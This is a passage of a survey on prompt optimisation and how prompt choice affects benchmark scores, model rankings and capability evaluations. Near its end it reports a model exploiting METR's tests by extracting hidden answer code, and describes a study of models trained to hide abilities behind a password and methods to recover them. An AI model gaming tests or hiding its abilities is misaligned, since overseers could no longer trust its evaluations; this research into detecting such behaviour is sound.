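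The chosen prompts closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one, and scored 5 to 7 points below the best. For most models, the chosen prompt had only about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt, and about a 27% chance of losing around 13 points. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly improve the results. The comparison with the best prompt is somewhat harsh, because that prompt was the one that scored highest on the test examples themselves, which inflates its score.

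The Flan-T5 searches nevertheless made real gains with 32 validation examples on two-class tasks. One likely reason is that pruning had already removed most of the unhelpful tokens. On RTE, even the median random prompt from the pruned pool beat the template, so a poorly chosen prompt from that pool would often have improved accuracy. Perez and colleagues used only sensible prompts as candidates, and these had no such advantage over the baseline.

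*True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, a reply by Schick and Schütze, showed that PET, which combines written instructions with fine-tuning on examples, performs strongly without a separate validation set if it is configured correctly. The difficulty of choosing one prompt from five examples therefore doesn't rule out few-shot learning in general.

### Can such a short prompt overfit?

Theory also gives a reason to expect prompts to work on new data. A neural network has millions of adjustable parameters and can memorise its training examples, but there are relatively few short sequences of tokens, so a short prompt has less room to do this. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a guarantee for image classification with CLIP. Each class has its own prompt, and CLIP assigns an image to the class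 whose prompt matches it best.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible prompt satisfies

$$R \le r + \sqrt{\frac{LK\ln|V| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *R* is the error rate on new data, *r* is the error rate on the *n* labelled examples used in the search, *L* is the number of tokens in each prompt, *K* is the number of classes, and |*V*| is the number of tokens to choose from. The bound holds for all prompts at once, so it doesn't matter which algorithm found the chosen prompt or how many prompts it tried.

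This version treats every sequence of tokens alike. A tighter bound uses a language model to give more plausible text a smaller penalty:

$$R \le r + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(\text{prompt}) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}$$

*P*(prompt) is the probability that the language model, LLaMA 7B, assigns to the text of all the class prompts together. On ImageNet, hand-written prompts had an error rate of 24.3% on the training images and 25.6% on the test images. The simple bound guaranteed an error below 44.8%. The tighter one guaranteed an error below 31.9%, which is unusually close to the test error for a bound of this kind.

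Akinwande and colleagues also ran greedy search on images with some labels replaced at random. Training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, so the prompts could not memorise the false labels.

These results depend on having many labelled examples. The next table shows how greedy search performed when Akinwande and colleagues used only 20 images per class. All figures are error rates in per cent.

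| Data | Error in the search | Error on the test | Simple bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full training data | 2.3 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 images per class | 2.0 | 13.8 | 167.5 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-100, full training data | 14.2 | 18.0 | 47.1 | 26.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 images per class | 15.6 | 36.7 | 180.1 | 63.7 |

With 20 images per class, the test error was 12 to 21 points higher than the error during the search, and the simple bound exceeded 100%, so it guaranteed nothing.

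The result is worse for Flan-T5. One five-token prompt serves all the classes, so *K* is 1. With a pool of 200 tokens, 32 validation examples and δ = 0.05, the simple bound adds 68 points to the validation error. Reducing this to 5 points would take about 5,900 labelled examples. The choice of prompt can carry 38 bits of information, and the labels of 32 two-class examples contain at most 32, so in principle there are enough prompts to match any set of labels, although the model may not respond to them flexibly enough. The tighter bound would probably not help, because a language model assigns a very low probability to strings such as "courses beschrieben serial vertical Über".

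Both bounds also assume that the underlying model did not train on the labelled examples used in the search. CLIP's developers have not disclosed its training data, so Akinwande and colleagues could not fully check this. Anyone applying the bounds to Flan-T5 would have to check whether its instruction training included the same tasks.

### Would another sample pick the same prompt?

If a search has found a clearly better prompt, other validation examples should lead to the same choice. Du, Liang and colleagues tested this in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), using 20 hand-written prompts for each of two tests, GSM8K and MMLU's exam questions. For each model and test, they ranked the prompts on five random subsets of 50, 100 or 200 questions. The table shows the average rank correlation between subsets, where 1 means identical rankings.

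| Model | Test | Correlation, 50 questions | Correlation, 200 questions | Different winners on five subsets of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | GSM8K | 0.67 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | MMLU | 0.28 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Phi-3 mini | GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.91 | 3 |
| Phi-3 mini | MMLU | 0.48 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 0.56 | 0.86 | 4 |

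Larger subsets gave more similar rankings, but the winner still varied between subsets of 200 questions. For Mistral on MMLU, five subsets produced five different winners. Du and colleagues describe rankings on MMLU as more stable than those on GSM8K, but their figures show this only for Qwen.

The rankings mostly agreed on which prompts were bad but put the good ones in different orders. If the top prompts are almost equally good, switching between them makes little difference to accuracy, so an unstable choice is not necessarily a poor one. But because the order is unstable, ranking first is only weak evidence that a prompt is better than the other good ones.

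Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its average score over several subsets minus a penalty for variation. They tested the chosen prompt on a subset that wasn't used to choose it. Across 18 combinations of model, test and subset size, the penalty improved accuracy in six, reduced it in four and made no difference in eight. The largest gain was 8.4 points, for Qwen on GSM8K with 50 questions, so the penalty may help when scores are very noisy.

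### Answers gained and answers lost

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) compares each test answer before and after GPT-5 rewrote the prompt, because a net gain doesn't show how many answers changed. The table shows six of the paper's nine results. The last column gives the McNemar test statistic, which is usually considered significant above 3.84.

| Test | Model | Items | Gained | Lost | Net | McNemar statistic |
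|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA (removing private details) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10.0 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 | 7.1 |
| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 | 1.2 |
| Hearsay (a legal classification task) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 0.1 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 0.1 |
| AIME | GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.1 |

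On the hearsay task, 13 answers changed for one model and 17 for the other, although the net change was only one answer for each. The net gains on IFBench and MMLU are similar, at 10 and 8 answers, but only the gain on IFBench is significant. On MMLU, the new prompt broke almost as many answers as it fixed. Someone who already relies on a classifier may therefore find that a prompt with slightly higher accuracy fails on cases that used to work.

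Results can vary between runs of the same prompt. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on the 42 IFBench items with GPT-4o-mini, one result changed. Ten changed after a different prompt was rewritten, so the new wording probably caused most of those ten changes.

The gains also shrank on new data. Over 17 runs that returned a rewritten prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation set and 5.2 on the test set. The largest shortfall was on the hearsay task with GPT-4.1 Mini, where accuracy rose from 76% to 96% on 25 validation items but only from 71.4% to 73.5% on the test set.

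### Faults that inflate a comparison

A separate test set gives the right answer on average only if nobody uses it to make choices. Chen's comparison of reinforcement learning with propose-and-select followed an earlier protocol, which tests the five prompts with the highest training rewards and reports the best test score. Chen acknowledges that this makes the absolute scores too optimistic but notes that it applies equally to both methods. If the five prompts are equally good and their errors are independent, the reported score will on average be about 1.2 standard errors too high, or 2.8 points on a test the size of RTE. A method whose five test scores vary more will also benefit more. Readers can spot this fault when a paper reports more test evaluations than search runs. The score should drop if the experimenters test only the prompt that ranked first before the test.

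A much larger error arises if the search can read the test examples. On the hearsay task, an earlier version of Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser raised accuracy from 68.8% to 73.4% when the 64 test items were hidden from it. When they deliberately gave it those items as feedback, accuracy reached 95.3%. A gain that large suggests this error if it disappears on fresh examples, as does a prompt that contains details from the test. Mitra and Mahmud searched their 19 main prompts for eight-word sequences from the data. Sixteen contained none, and the other three contained only generic phrases, though this check would miss paraphrases.

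Training and test data can also overlap by accident. Chen found and corrected such an overlap in the earlier software for tasks that require inferring an instruction from examples. A search for duplicates will reveal exact copies. If the copies affected the result, accuracy will have risen more on the shared examples than on the others. Long instructions have room for details of particular examples, so overlap probably affects them more than it affects five-token prompts.

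Some measures add a further selection. Worst-group accuracy, for example, counts only the group of examples with the lowest accuracy. On all three of Marchenko and Somov's benchmarks, chance alone raised the best prompt's worst-group accuracy about three times as much as its accuracy over the whole test. Worst-group accuracy can also understate a real gain. One prompt raised accuracy on comments in Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points, but the reported gain was only 2.4 points because German then became the worst language. A sign of these problems is that the worst group changes between prompts or between samples of the test.

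Hidden validation data is harder for readers to detect, because the only sign of it may be a prompt or setting whose origin the paper does not explain. Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers list every prompt they considered, count all the labelled examples that influenced any choice, and report how many times they ran the test, which should ideally be once.

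## Does prompt choice change which model looks better?

Changing the prompt often changes the order of models with similar scores, but it rarely moves a weak model past a much stronger one. A new prompt can suit one model better than another, as when optimised prompts moved Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from third to first on chess puzzles. But some models' scores are so close that measuring them again with the same prompt might also change their order.

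### Five models before and after optimisation

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, scored five models on eight datasets with one shared prompt. They then optimised the instruction separately for each model and scored them again. They withheld the models' names for confidentiality, but three are closed and two are open, with 8 billion and 123 billion parameters. During optimisation, GPT-4o gave feedback on each prompt, and a new instruction replaced the old one only if it scored higher on up to 100 validation examples.

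They compared the two orders with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether the same one leads both times. If *P* pairs keep their order and *Q* pairs reverse it, then

$$\tau = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

where *T* counts pairs tied only in the first order and *U* counts pairs tied only in the second. A tau of 1 means identical orders, −1 means a complete reversal, and unrelated orders average 0.

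On one dataset, in which the model plays a product consultant, the five models ranked C, A, D, E, B before prompt optimisation and E, A, B, D, C after it. Of the ten pairs of models, three kept their order (A ahead of D, A ahead of B, and E ahead of B) and seven reversed, so Kendall's tau is (3 − 7)/10 = −0.40. Model C fell from first to last because its score dropped by 3.4 points while the others gained 6 to 11.

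| Dataset | Task | Test examples | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Assistant Routing | Sort requests into three types | 158 | 0.95 |
| Copilot Help Docs | Answer questions from product documents | 61 | 0.53 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in five subjects | 833 | 0.40 |
| EDDE | Extract data from delivery notes | 96 | 0.40 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 300 | 0.11 |
| Text-to-SQL | Turn a request into a structured query | 56 | 0.00 |
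| OpenbookQA | Multiple-choice science questions | 500 | −0.11 |
| Copilot Consultancy | Advise on company products | 74 | −0.40 |

The mean tau is 0.23. Sadjoli and colleagues also optimised the solved examples in the prompt for three benchmarks. Tau was then −0.11 on GSM8K, 0.40 on OpenbookQA and 0.80 on MMLU, with a mean of 0.36.

These values are close to what randomly ordering the models would give. For five randomly ordered models, tau has a standard deviation of 0.41, so the mean over eight datasets has a standard error of 0.14. A mean of 0.23 is only 1.6 standard errors above zero.

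However, prompts may not have caused all of the changes in ranking. With the shared prompt, all five models scored within 4.3 points of each other on GSM8K, where each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If two models truly differ by 2 points and the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.3 points, the weaker model will score higher on about a fifth of tests. Two tests with the same prompt will then rank the models differently 31% of the time. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation once and did not rescore the shared prompt on new questions, so we don't know how low tau would have been if the prompt had stayed the same.

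Some of the changes are too large to be noise. Model D, the smallest of the five, gained 11.7 points on GSM8K and went from joint third to first. Model B gained 48.5 points on data extraction, where it had been returning empty results. On the routing task, no score moved by more than 1.9 points, and the models' ranking barely changed.

Other limits make the average hard to generalise. Sadjoli and colleagues used only two optimisers, and the same model gave the feedback in both. The Text-to-SQL dataset has only 56 examples, and they tested on all of them, so the optimiser had already seen nearly all the test data. The published MMLU scores after optimisation are copies of the GSM8K scores, so nobody can recompute the MMLU tau.

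### Models that are further apart

The ranking of models was more stable when Aali and colleagues tested six models on seven benchmarks. They compared the standard prompts from HELM, a public evaluation framework, with four alternatives built with DSPy. One used the same instruction in DSPy's format, one added an instruction to reason step by step, and two also used a search for solved examples or better instructions. Using each model's best prompt raised its score by six points on average and still changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks.

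The table gives the tau, calculated from the published scores, between the models' ranking under HELM's prompt and their ranking when each model gets its best prompt.

| Benchmark | Tau | Largest changes in order |
|---|---|---|
| HeadQA, medical exam questions | 1.00 | None |
| MedBullets, medical exam questions | 1.00 | None |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.87 | Llama 3.3 70B passes GPT-4o |
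| MedCalc-Bench, medical calculations | 0.73 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet passes o3 Mini for first place |
| Medec, errors in medical notes | 0.73 | Llama 3.3 70B rises from fifth to third |
| MMLU-Pro, hard exam questions | 0.60 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet passes o3 Mini for first place |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.33 | Qwen3 4B rises from sixth to second |

The mean tau is 0.75, compared with 0.23 for Sadjoli and colleagues' five models. One likely reason is that the six models differ more in ability. Their averages under HELM's prompt run from 47.8% for Qwen3 4B to 70.9% for o3 Mini. The lowest tau is on GSM8K, where the models' starting scores were closest together. If we rank the models by their average over all seven benchmarks, the order doesn't change.

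When the leader changed, the new lead was sometimes too small to show which model was better. On MedCalc-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet started 13 points behind o3 Mini and finished 0.6 points ahead. Changing the prompt clearly closed the gap, but the final order is uncertain. The change on GSM8K is much clearer, where GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead.

Most of the gain came from asking for step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the same instruction in DSPy's format, 66.2% with reasoning and 66.3% with the two searches. Giving every model the same reasoning prompt also brought their ranking closer to the one under their best prompts, with a mean tau of 0.86. A better fixed prompt can therefore reduce the need to optimise prompts for each model. These results are from single runs, and picking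 the best of five prompts by its test score makes the final figures slightly too high.

### From last place to first

An embedding model turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Many of these models accept a short instruction, which changes the vector to suit the task. On the MTEB leaderboard for embedding models, developers can choose the instruction used for their own model.

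In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six small embedding models on 11 tasks, with about 40 instructions for each task. With the instructions used on the leaderboard, bge-small came last. It came first when it got its best instruction on every task and the other five models got their worst. The same treatment could put any of the six in first place.

This shows how far someone who controls every prompt could distort a comparison, for example by reporting results selectively. A developer who submits a model controls only that model's instructions. In the main analysis, bge-large rose from fifth to third when it had its best instructions and its rivals had their usual ones. When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen resampled the tasks and instructions 1,000 times, its average rank improved only from 4.1 to 3.9. The other two BGE models gained about one place each, and none of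 the three passed the two leaders.

The BGE models had room to improve because the leaderboard gave them the instruction "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" on every task. That instruction suits a search engine, but the tasks included classifying the sentiment of tweets. Most of the other models' reported scores were above the median for the instructions tested, which could be because developers report the instruction that worked best.

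### Rewording one prompt for every model

The ranking of models can also change when every model gets the same new wording. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) wrote an average of 240 versions of the instruction for each of ten simple language tasks and 175 for each of 15 harder ones. They measured how well the rankings from different versions agreed using Kendall's *W*, which is roughly the average rank correlation between two versions and equals 1 if every version ranks the models identically. *W* ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the simple tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the harder ones.

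They also report that 15 of the 25 tasks had a pair of versions with a negative tau. This describes only the worst of the more than 15,000 pairs that 175 versions make, so it doesn't show that negative values are common. One small edit, changing "excludes" to "lacks", lowered the performance of Flan-T5 large by 28% on average and raised that of its larger relative, Flan-T5 XL, by 46%.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports a mean tau of 0.68 for the overall score across 15 models and three prompts. Some models moved by as many as seven places, mostly in the middle of the table, where many models have similar scores. The top and bottom groups remained separate under all three prompts.

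### Average, spread or best?

If one prompt can mislead, an evaluator can use several and report the average, the spread or the best score for each model. These can favour different models. Suppose model X averages 80% over all reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, and model Y averages 77% with a standard deviation of 4. On average, X is better. If a developer tries 20 prompts on each, the best will average about 81.9% for X and 84.5% for Y, so Y is better for someone willing to search. With a single random prompt for each model, Y will appear better 23% of the time. (This assumes bell curves and ignores error from the choice of test questions.)

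Mizrahi and colleagues found a real case of this. On the simple language tasks, models based on Meta's LLaMA matched those based on Google's T5 when each had its best instruction, but did worse on average because many wordings caused them to fail. The right summary depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Summary | Question it answers | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts | How well will the model do for people who each word the request in their own way? | About 3 to 140, for an error of up to one point |
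| Spread (standard deviation) | How far from the average might a score under one prompt be? | About 50, for a standard error of a tenth of the spread |
| Best prompt for each model | How well could the model do for someone who tunes the prompt? | No fixed number, because the best score rises with each extra try |

Comparing models by their best scores is fair only if every model gets the same search budget and fresh test questions. Some benchmarks report more than one summary score. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), for example, reports a maximum, an average and a combination of the two for Italian-language models.

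The figure of 3 to 140 prompts for the average follows from variances in *RELIABLEEVAL* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025), which also proposes a way to choose the number. The evaluator sets a margin of error, such as one percentage point, and a confidence level, such as 90%, and decides which kinds of rewording to allow. They then score one reference model with 100 random prompts, draw many smaller subsets of those scores, and find the smallest subset size whose average falls within the margin of the full average with the chosen confidence. Finally, they score every model with that many prompts.

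If the averages follow a bell curve and σ is the standard deviation between prompts in percentage points, the number needed for a one-point margin at 90% confidence is roughly

$$n \approx (1.645\,\sigma)^2$$

On GPQA and the factual questions of SimpleQA, Lior and colleagues found standard deviations that ranged from about 1 to 7 points across five leading models of 2024 and 2025. A standard deviation of 1 point requires about 3 prompts, and one of 7.1 points requires about 140, so a number of prompts chosen for a steady reference model could be far too small for another model. Lior and colleagues found that the small Llama 3.1 8B gave a safe upper limit for Llama 3.3 70B, so the first step would take little compute, but they checked only that pair.

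They apply the same margin, one percentage point, to the variance as to the average. As a fraction, that is 0.01, and the largest variance they report is 0.0051. Because the margin is larger than the variance itself, an evaluator who wants a precise figure for the spread needs a smaller margin.

*DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, covers far more of the possible prompts. They took 7,800 multiple-choice questions and varied the numbering, separators and order of the options, the wording of the instruction, and whether the prompt included solved examples. Together, these changes give more than 6,500 versions of a question. The collection contains about 250 million outputs from small open models and took about 5,000 GPU hours to produce. Other researchers can use it to calculate the average, spread or maximum without running the models again.

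With so many prompt versions, the range of scores alone can mislead. OLMoE's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ran from 1% to 99%. But some versions always put the correct option first and others always put it last, so a model that tends to choose the first option would score very high on some and very low on others. Averaging each instruction's scores over the other prompt variations gives a better idea of the effect of wording. For Mistral 7B, these averages differed by 8 points between the best and worst instructions. Adding solved examples narrowed the spread, although ranges of more than 20 points remained on several datasets.

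Habba and colleagues also tested ways to find a good prompt without trying them all. Choosing each feature separately, such as the numbering style or the separator, worked better than choosing the prompt with the highest observed score. In a sample of 120 prompts, for example, each of the six numbering styles appears about 20 times, so its average score is much less noisy than the score of any one prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring prompt became reliable only after tens of millions of outputs. Choosing each feature separately could still miss a combination that works unusually well.

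### Does the scoring cause the sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. For example, a rule based on shared words gives "Fifty years" half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". A prompt that leads a model to write the number as a word therefore lowers the model's score, even though the answer is still right.

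They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each. Under the usual scoring rules, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and another language model judged them, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the models also changed less from prompt to prompt. The table gives the average rank correlation between prompts, using the same models in both columns.

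| Benchmark | Usual scoring rule | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA, questions about stories | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Hua and colleagues also report higher correlations for the judge on the three multiple-choice tests, including 0.90 on GPQA Diamond. These figures include three closed models that they could not score with the usual rule, and adding models of different strength makes a ranking more stable. With only the four models that both methods scored, the judge's correlation on GPQA Diamond is only 0.50. The ranking on MATH was stable under both methods because its scoring rule already recognises equivalent ways of writing an answer.

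On the multiple-choice tests, switching to the judge changed how the model answered as well as how its answers were marked. The usual rule compared the probabilities of the answer options, so there was no written answer for it to overlook. Label bias can distort such a comparison, and letting the model write its answer may avoid this. The Flan-T5 searches also compare probabilities, so for them this objection would mean that the search corrects label bias.

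The optimisation results of Sadjoli and colleagues partly support the objection. In one GSM8K problem, Model D correctly worked out that 91 trees were left, but ended its answer with "after 10 years". The scoring program took the last number, 10, and marked the answer wrong. The optimised prompt included an instruction to put the final answer prominently at the end. On OpenbookQA, Model A rose from 66.4% to 96.8% after optimisation, but it had already scored 97.4% when the original prompt included examples. The OpenbookQA scorer looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter, so the initial low score probably reflects the format of the answers. Rigid matching cannot explain the largest reversal, on Copilot Consultancy, because GPT-4o graded that test, though some of the reversal could be noise, since the test had 74 questions.

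Scoring also can't explain much of the gain from step-by-step reasoning. On MedCalc-Bench, Aali and colleagues kept the instructions and examples the same and changed only whether the model reasoned before answering. GPT-4o's average rose from 19.9% to 26.8%, and Qwen3 4B's from 8.7% to 21.7%. The reasoning probably helped the models do the calculations.

Embedding models provide a cleaner test because they don't write answers. Even so, one model's accuracy on a task about Amazon reviews ranged from 80.8% to 95.8% depending on the instruction. The worst instruction, "Assign a category to this text:", leaves out what the categories are about, so part of the difference comes from missing information and not only from wording.

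In the SimpleQA tests by Lior and colleagues, a language model judged the answers, yet one tested model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 7 points between prompts. Each prompt was run on a different sample of 1,000 questions, but that would account for a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points.

Newer models also seem robust to paraphrasing, at least on multiple-choice questions. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to the text that left the correct answer the same. For seven of eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, the worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points on average. The eighth, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points. Typing errors and similar damage to the text lowered every model's accuracy by between 6 and 9 points.

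A single change to the prompt altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting even one swap between neighbours. Some changes affected the order much more than others. Without solved examples in the prompt, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.63 to 0.67 after adding quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and 0.87 to 0.91 after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation. Romanou and colleagues asked for the letter of the correct option, so some of the effect could still come from the form of the answers.

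Hua and colleagues had human annotators mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. The verdict was the same under every prompt for 73% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, this was true of 52%, so for nearly half of those questions, at least one prompt changed whether Gemma 2 was right.

Using a judge adds another prompt to the evaluation. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared four models using five wordings of the judge's instructions. When the judge assessed whether answers to reading questions were correct, the average tau between wordings was 0.18, and the top models changed places. Each comparison used only 100 examples, so close scores may again explain part of the instability. For mathematics, a program that recognises equivalent answers, like the one for MATH, needs no judge prompt.

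## What can a capability evaluation conclude from one fixed prompt?

A high score under one fixed prompt is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because a different prompt might have raised the score. Prompt search reduces this uncertainty but can't remove it, since another search might find a better prompt.

### Why a score is only a lower bound

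Let *s(p)* be the model's true accuracy with prompt *p*, and let *M* be the highest accuracy that any prompt in the set *P* can produce. By definition,

$$s(p) \le M \quad \text{for every } p \in P$$

This inequality holds for both fixed and searched prompts, so each score is a lower bound on *M*, and the highest score is the most informative. A search that lowers the score does not weaken the bound, because the evaluator can keep the higher score. On MRPC, Flan-T5 base scored 69.1% with the template alone and 65.9% after greedy search, so the bound stays at 69.1%.

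No collection of such scores gives an upper bound. Even five-token prompts are too numerous to try them all, and *P* can always grow. If the evaluator also allows longer prompts, solved examples, tools or further training, *M* will either stay the same or increase.

The inequality applies to true accuracy, so an evaluator has to measure the score on new examples and allow for sampling error. With the prompt that greedy search found for QNLI, the model answered 80.07% of 5,463 test questions correctly, with a standard error of 0.54 points. An evaluator can be 95% confident that the true accuracy with this prompt is above 79.2%.

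The successes also have to be genuine. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated the same way. In one case it extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Prompts can influence how often a model exploits a test, so a prompt search that rewards only the score might select prompts that encourage exploits.

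The lower-bound argument works for abilities but not for tendencies. An alignment evaluation may measure how often a model lies or flatters the user, and the highest rate under any prompt shows only what someone can lead the model to do. The rate in ordinary use is an average over the prompts people write. Estimating it takes many wordings, with repeated runs of each to separate the effect of wording from random variation. The form of the question also matters. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a study by Gringras of six frontier models in four configurations. The software around the model had little effect on measured safety once Gringras held the evaluation format constant.

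### A threshold of 75%

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can score 75% on QNLI, a harmless task for which this threshold is only illustrative. Flan-T5 base scored 62.4% with the fixed template, 69.5% with swarm search, 70.5% with evolutionary search and 80.1% with greedy search, so only the greedy search result would trigger the safeguards.

The alarm is correct, because the model can score above 75% with that prompt. It could already do so when the other methods raised no alarm. Their scores were accurate, but a developer who took any of them as the model's limit would have left out the safeguards.

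Zhou and colleagues report averages over five runs for most methods. An average is the wrong summary for this decision because one run above the threshold is enough to show that the model can pass it. The next table gives estimates of how often a run would exceed the threshold, assuming that results are normally distributed with the published mean and standard deviation.

| Method | Average score | Chance that one run passes 75% | Chance that at least one of five passes |
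|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a few examples | 67.9 | 5% | 21% |
| Swarm search | 69.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Evolutionary search | 70.5 | 1% | 7% |
| RLPrompt | 74.9 | 48% | 96% |

RLPrompt's average is just below the threshold, but five new runs would almost certainly include one above it. Picking the best of the five by test score inflates the result very little here, because the standard error is 0.6 points, compared with 3.4 points of variation between runs.

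Fine-tuning did worse here than every pruned search. With so few labelled examples, it underestimated what Flan-T5 base could do, even though evaluators sometimes treat fine-tuning as the strongest form of elicitation.

### How reassuring is a low score?

A score below the threshold is reassuring only if the method would probably have raised an alarm for a model that could pass. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model can pass under some prompt, and let *d* be the chance that the method reveals this ability if it exists. If there are no false alarms, the probability that the model can pass despite a low score is

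$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

Before testing, a model might have a 50% chance of being able to pass. If a fixed prompt reveals the ability in 20% of the models that have it, a low score lowers the probability that this model can pass only to 44%. If another method reveals the ability in 80% of them, a low score lowers that probability to 17%.

Nobody can measure *d* on ordinary models because nobody knows their true limits. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) avoids this problem by using models whose limits are known. It trained language models to hide an ability unless the input contains a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Some were standard password-locked models. Others used a new method based on circuit-breaking, which is training that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen inputs. The circuit-breaking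 models were harder to unlock.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, but activation steering, which directly changes a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On writing code, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability of the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques also seemed to help. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator has the necessary access.

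Failure to find an ability by prompting is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks it on open-ended tasks than on multiple-choice ones, at least when training has hidden the ability. The multiple-choice result is more relevant to QNLI, where the model also chooses between fixed answers. But Flan-T5 was not trained to hide its ability behind a password. Its low score under the template may have come from label bias or an unclear task description. A method that recovers deliberately hidden abilities might not overcome these problems, and one that overcomes them might not recover hidden abilities.

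### What do current rules require?

The most detailed official standard is the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety rules, published in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cover the most capable models. The experts who led the drafting assumed these rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission could begin enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

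Companies that sign commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The listed techniques include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools and extra computing time. The effort must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the risk scenario, and must also match how the company expects people to use the model. One untuned prompt would rarely meet this standard, since someone misusing the model can easily try several.

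The Code also gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum time for most evaluations. Evaluators must have engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores, and a large enough computing budget for repeated runs. Where appropriate, they also get access to raw outputs, such as the probabilities that token searches use.

These requirements apply to full risk assessments, which a company must carry out at least before releasing a model. The Code allows lighter checks during development that don't have to meet the elicitation standard. A fixed prompt is useful for these checks because it takes little effort to run and shows whether a new version performs differently under the same conditions. It is also the right test for someone who plans to use the model with exactly that prompt.

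Another part of the Code lets companies skip independent outside evaluation for a model that is similarly safe to an existing one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the older one on suitable benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. If both models are tested with the same prompt and it suits the new model badly, the new model's lower score could help it qualify. The Code requires a wide safety margin for measurement error, and that margin should account for the effect of the prompt.

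METR (2024) offers more practical guidance for testing agents. Evaluators improve the agent on a development set and then run it on a separate test set. They sort the failures that remain into three groups:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent formats its answer wrongly or submits it unchecked with plenty of budget left | Fixes it, even during the final test, or counts the run as a success |
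| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept | Tries to fix it on the development set, then counts what remains |
| Trade-off | Careful checking helps on some tasks but uses up the budget on others | Either treats it as spurious or fixes the main cases on the development set |

Label bias resembles a spurious failure in that the errors are mostly toward one label and have little to do with ability. But METR expects the fix for a spurious failure to work on almost all other tasks, and a prompt string found for one task often fails on the next. Whether or not the bias counts as spurious, the evaluator should try to correct it before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

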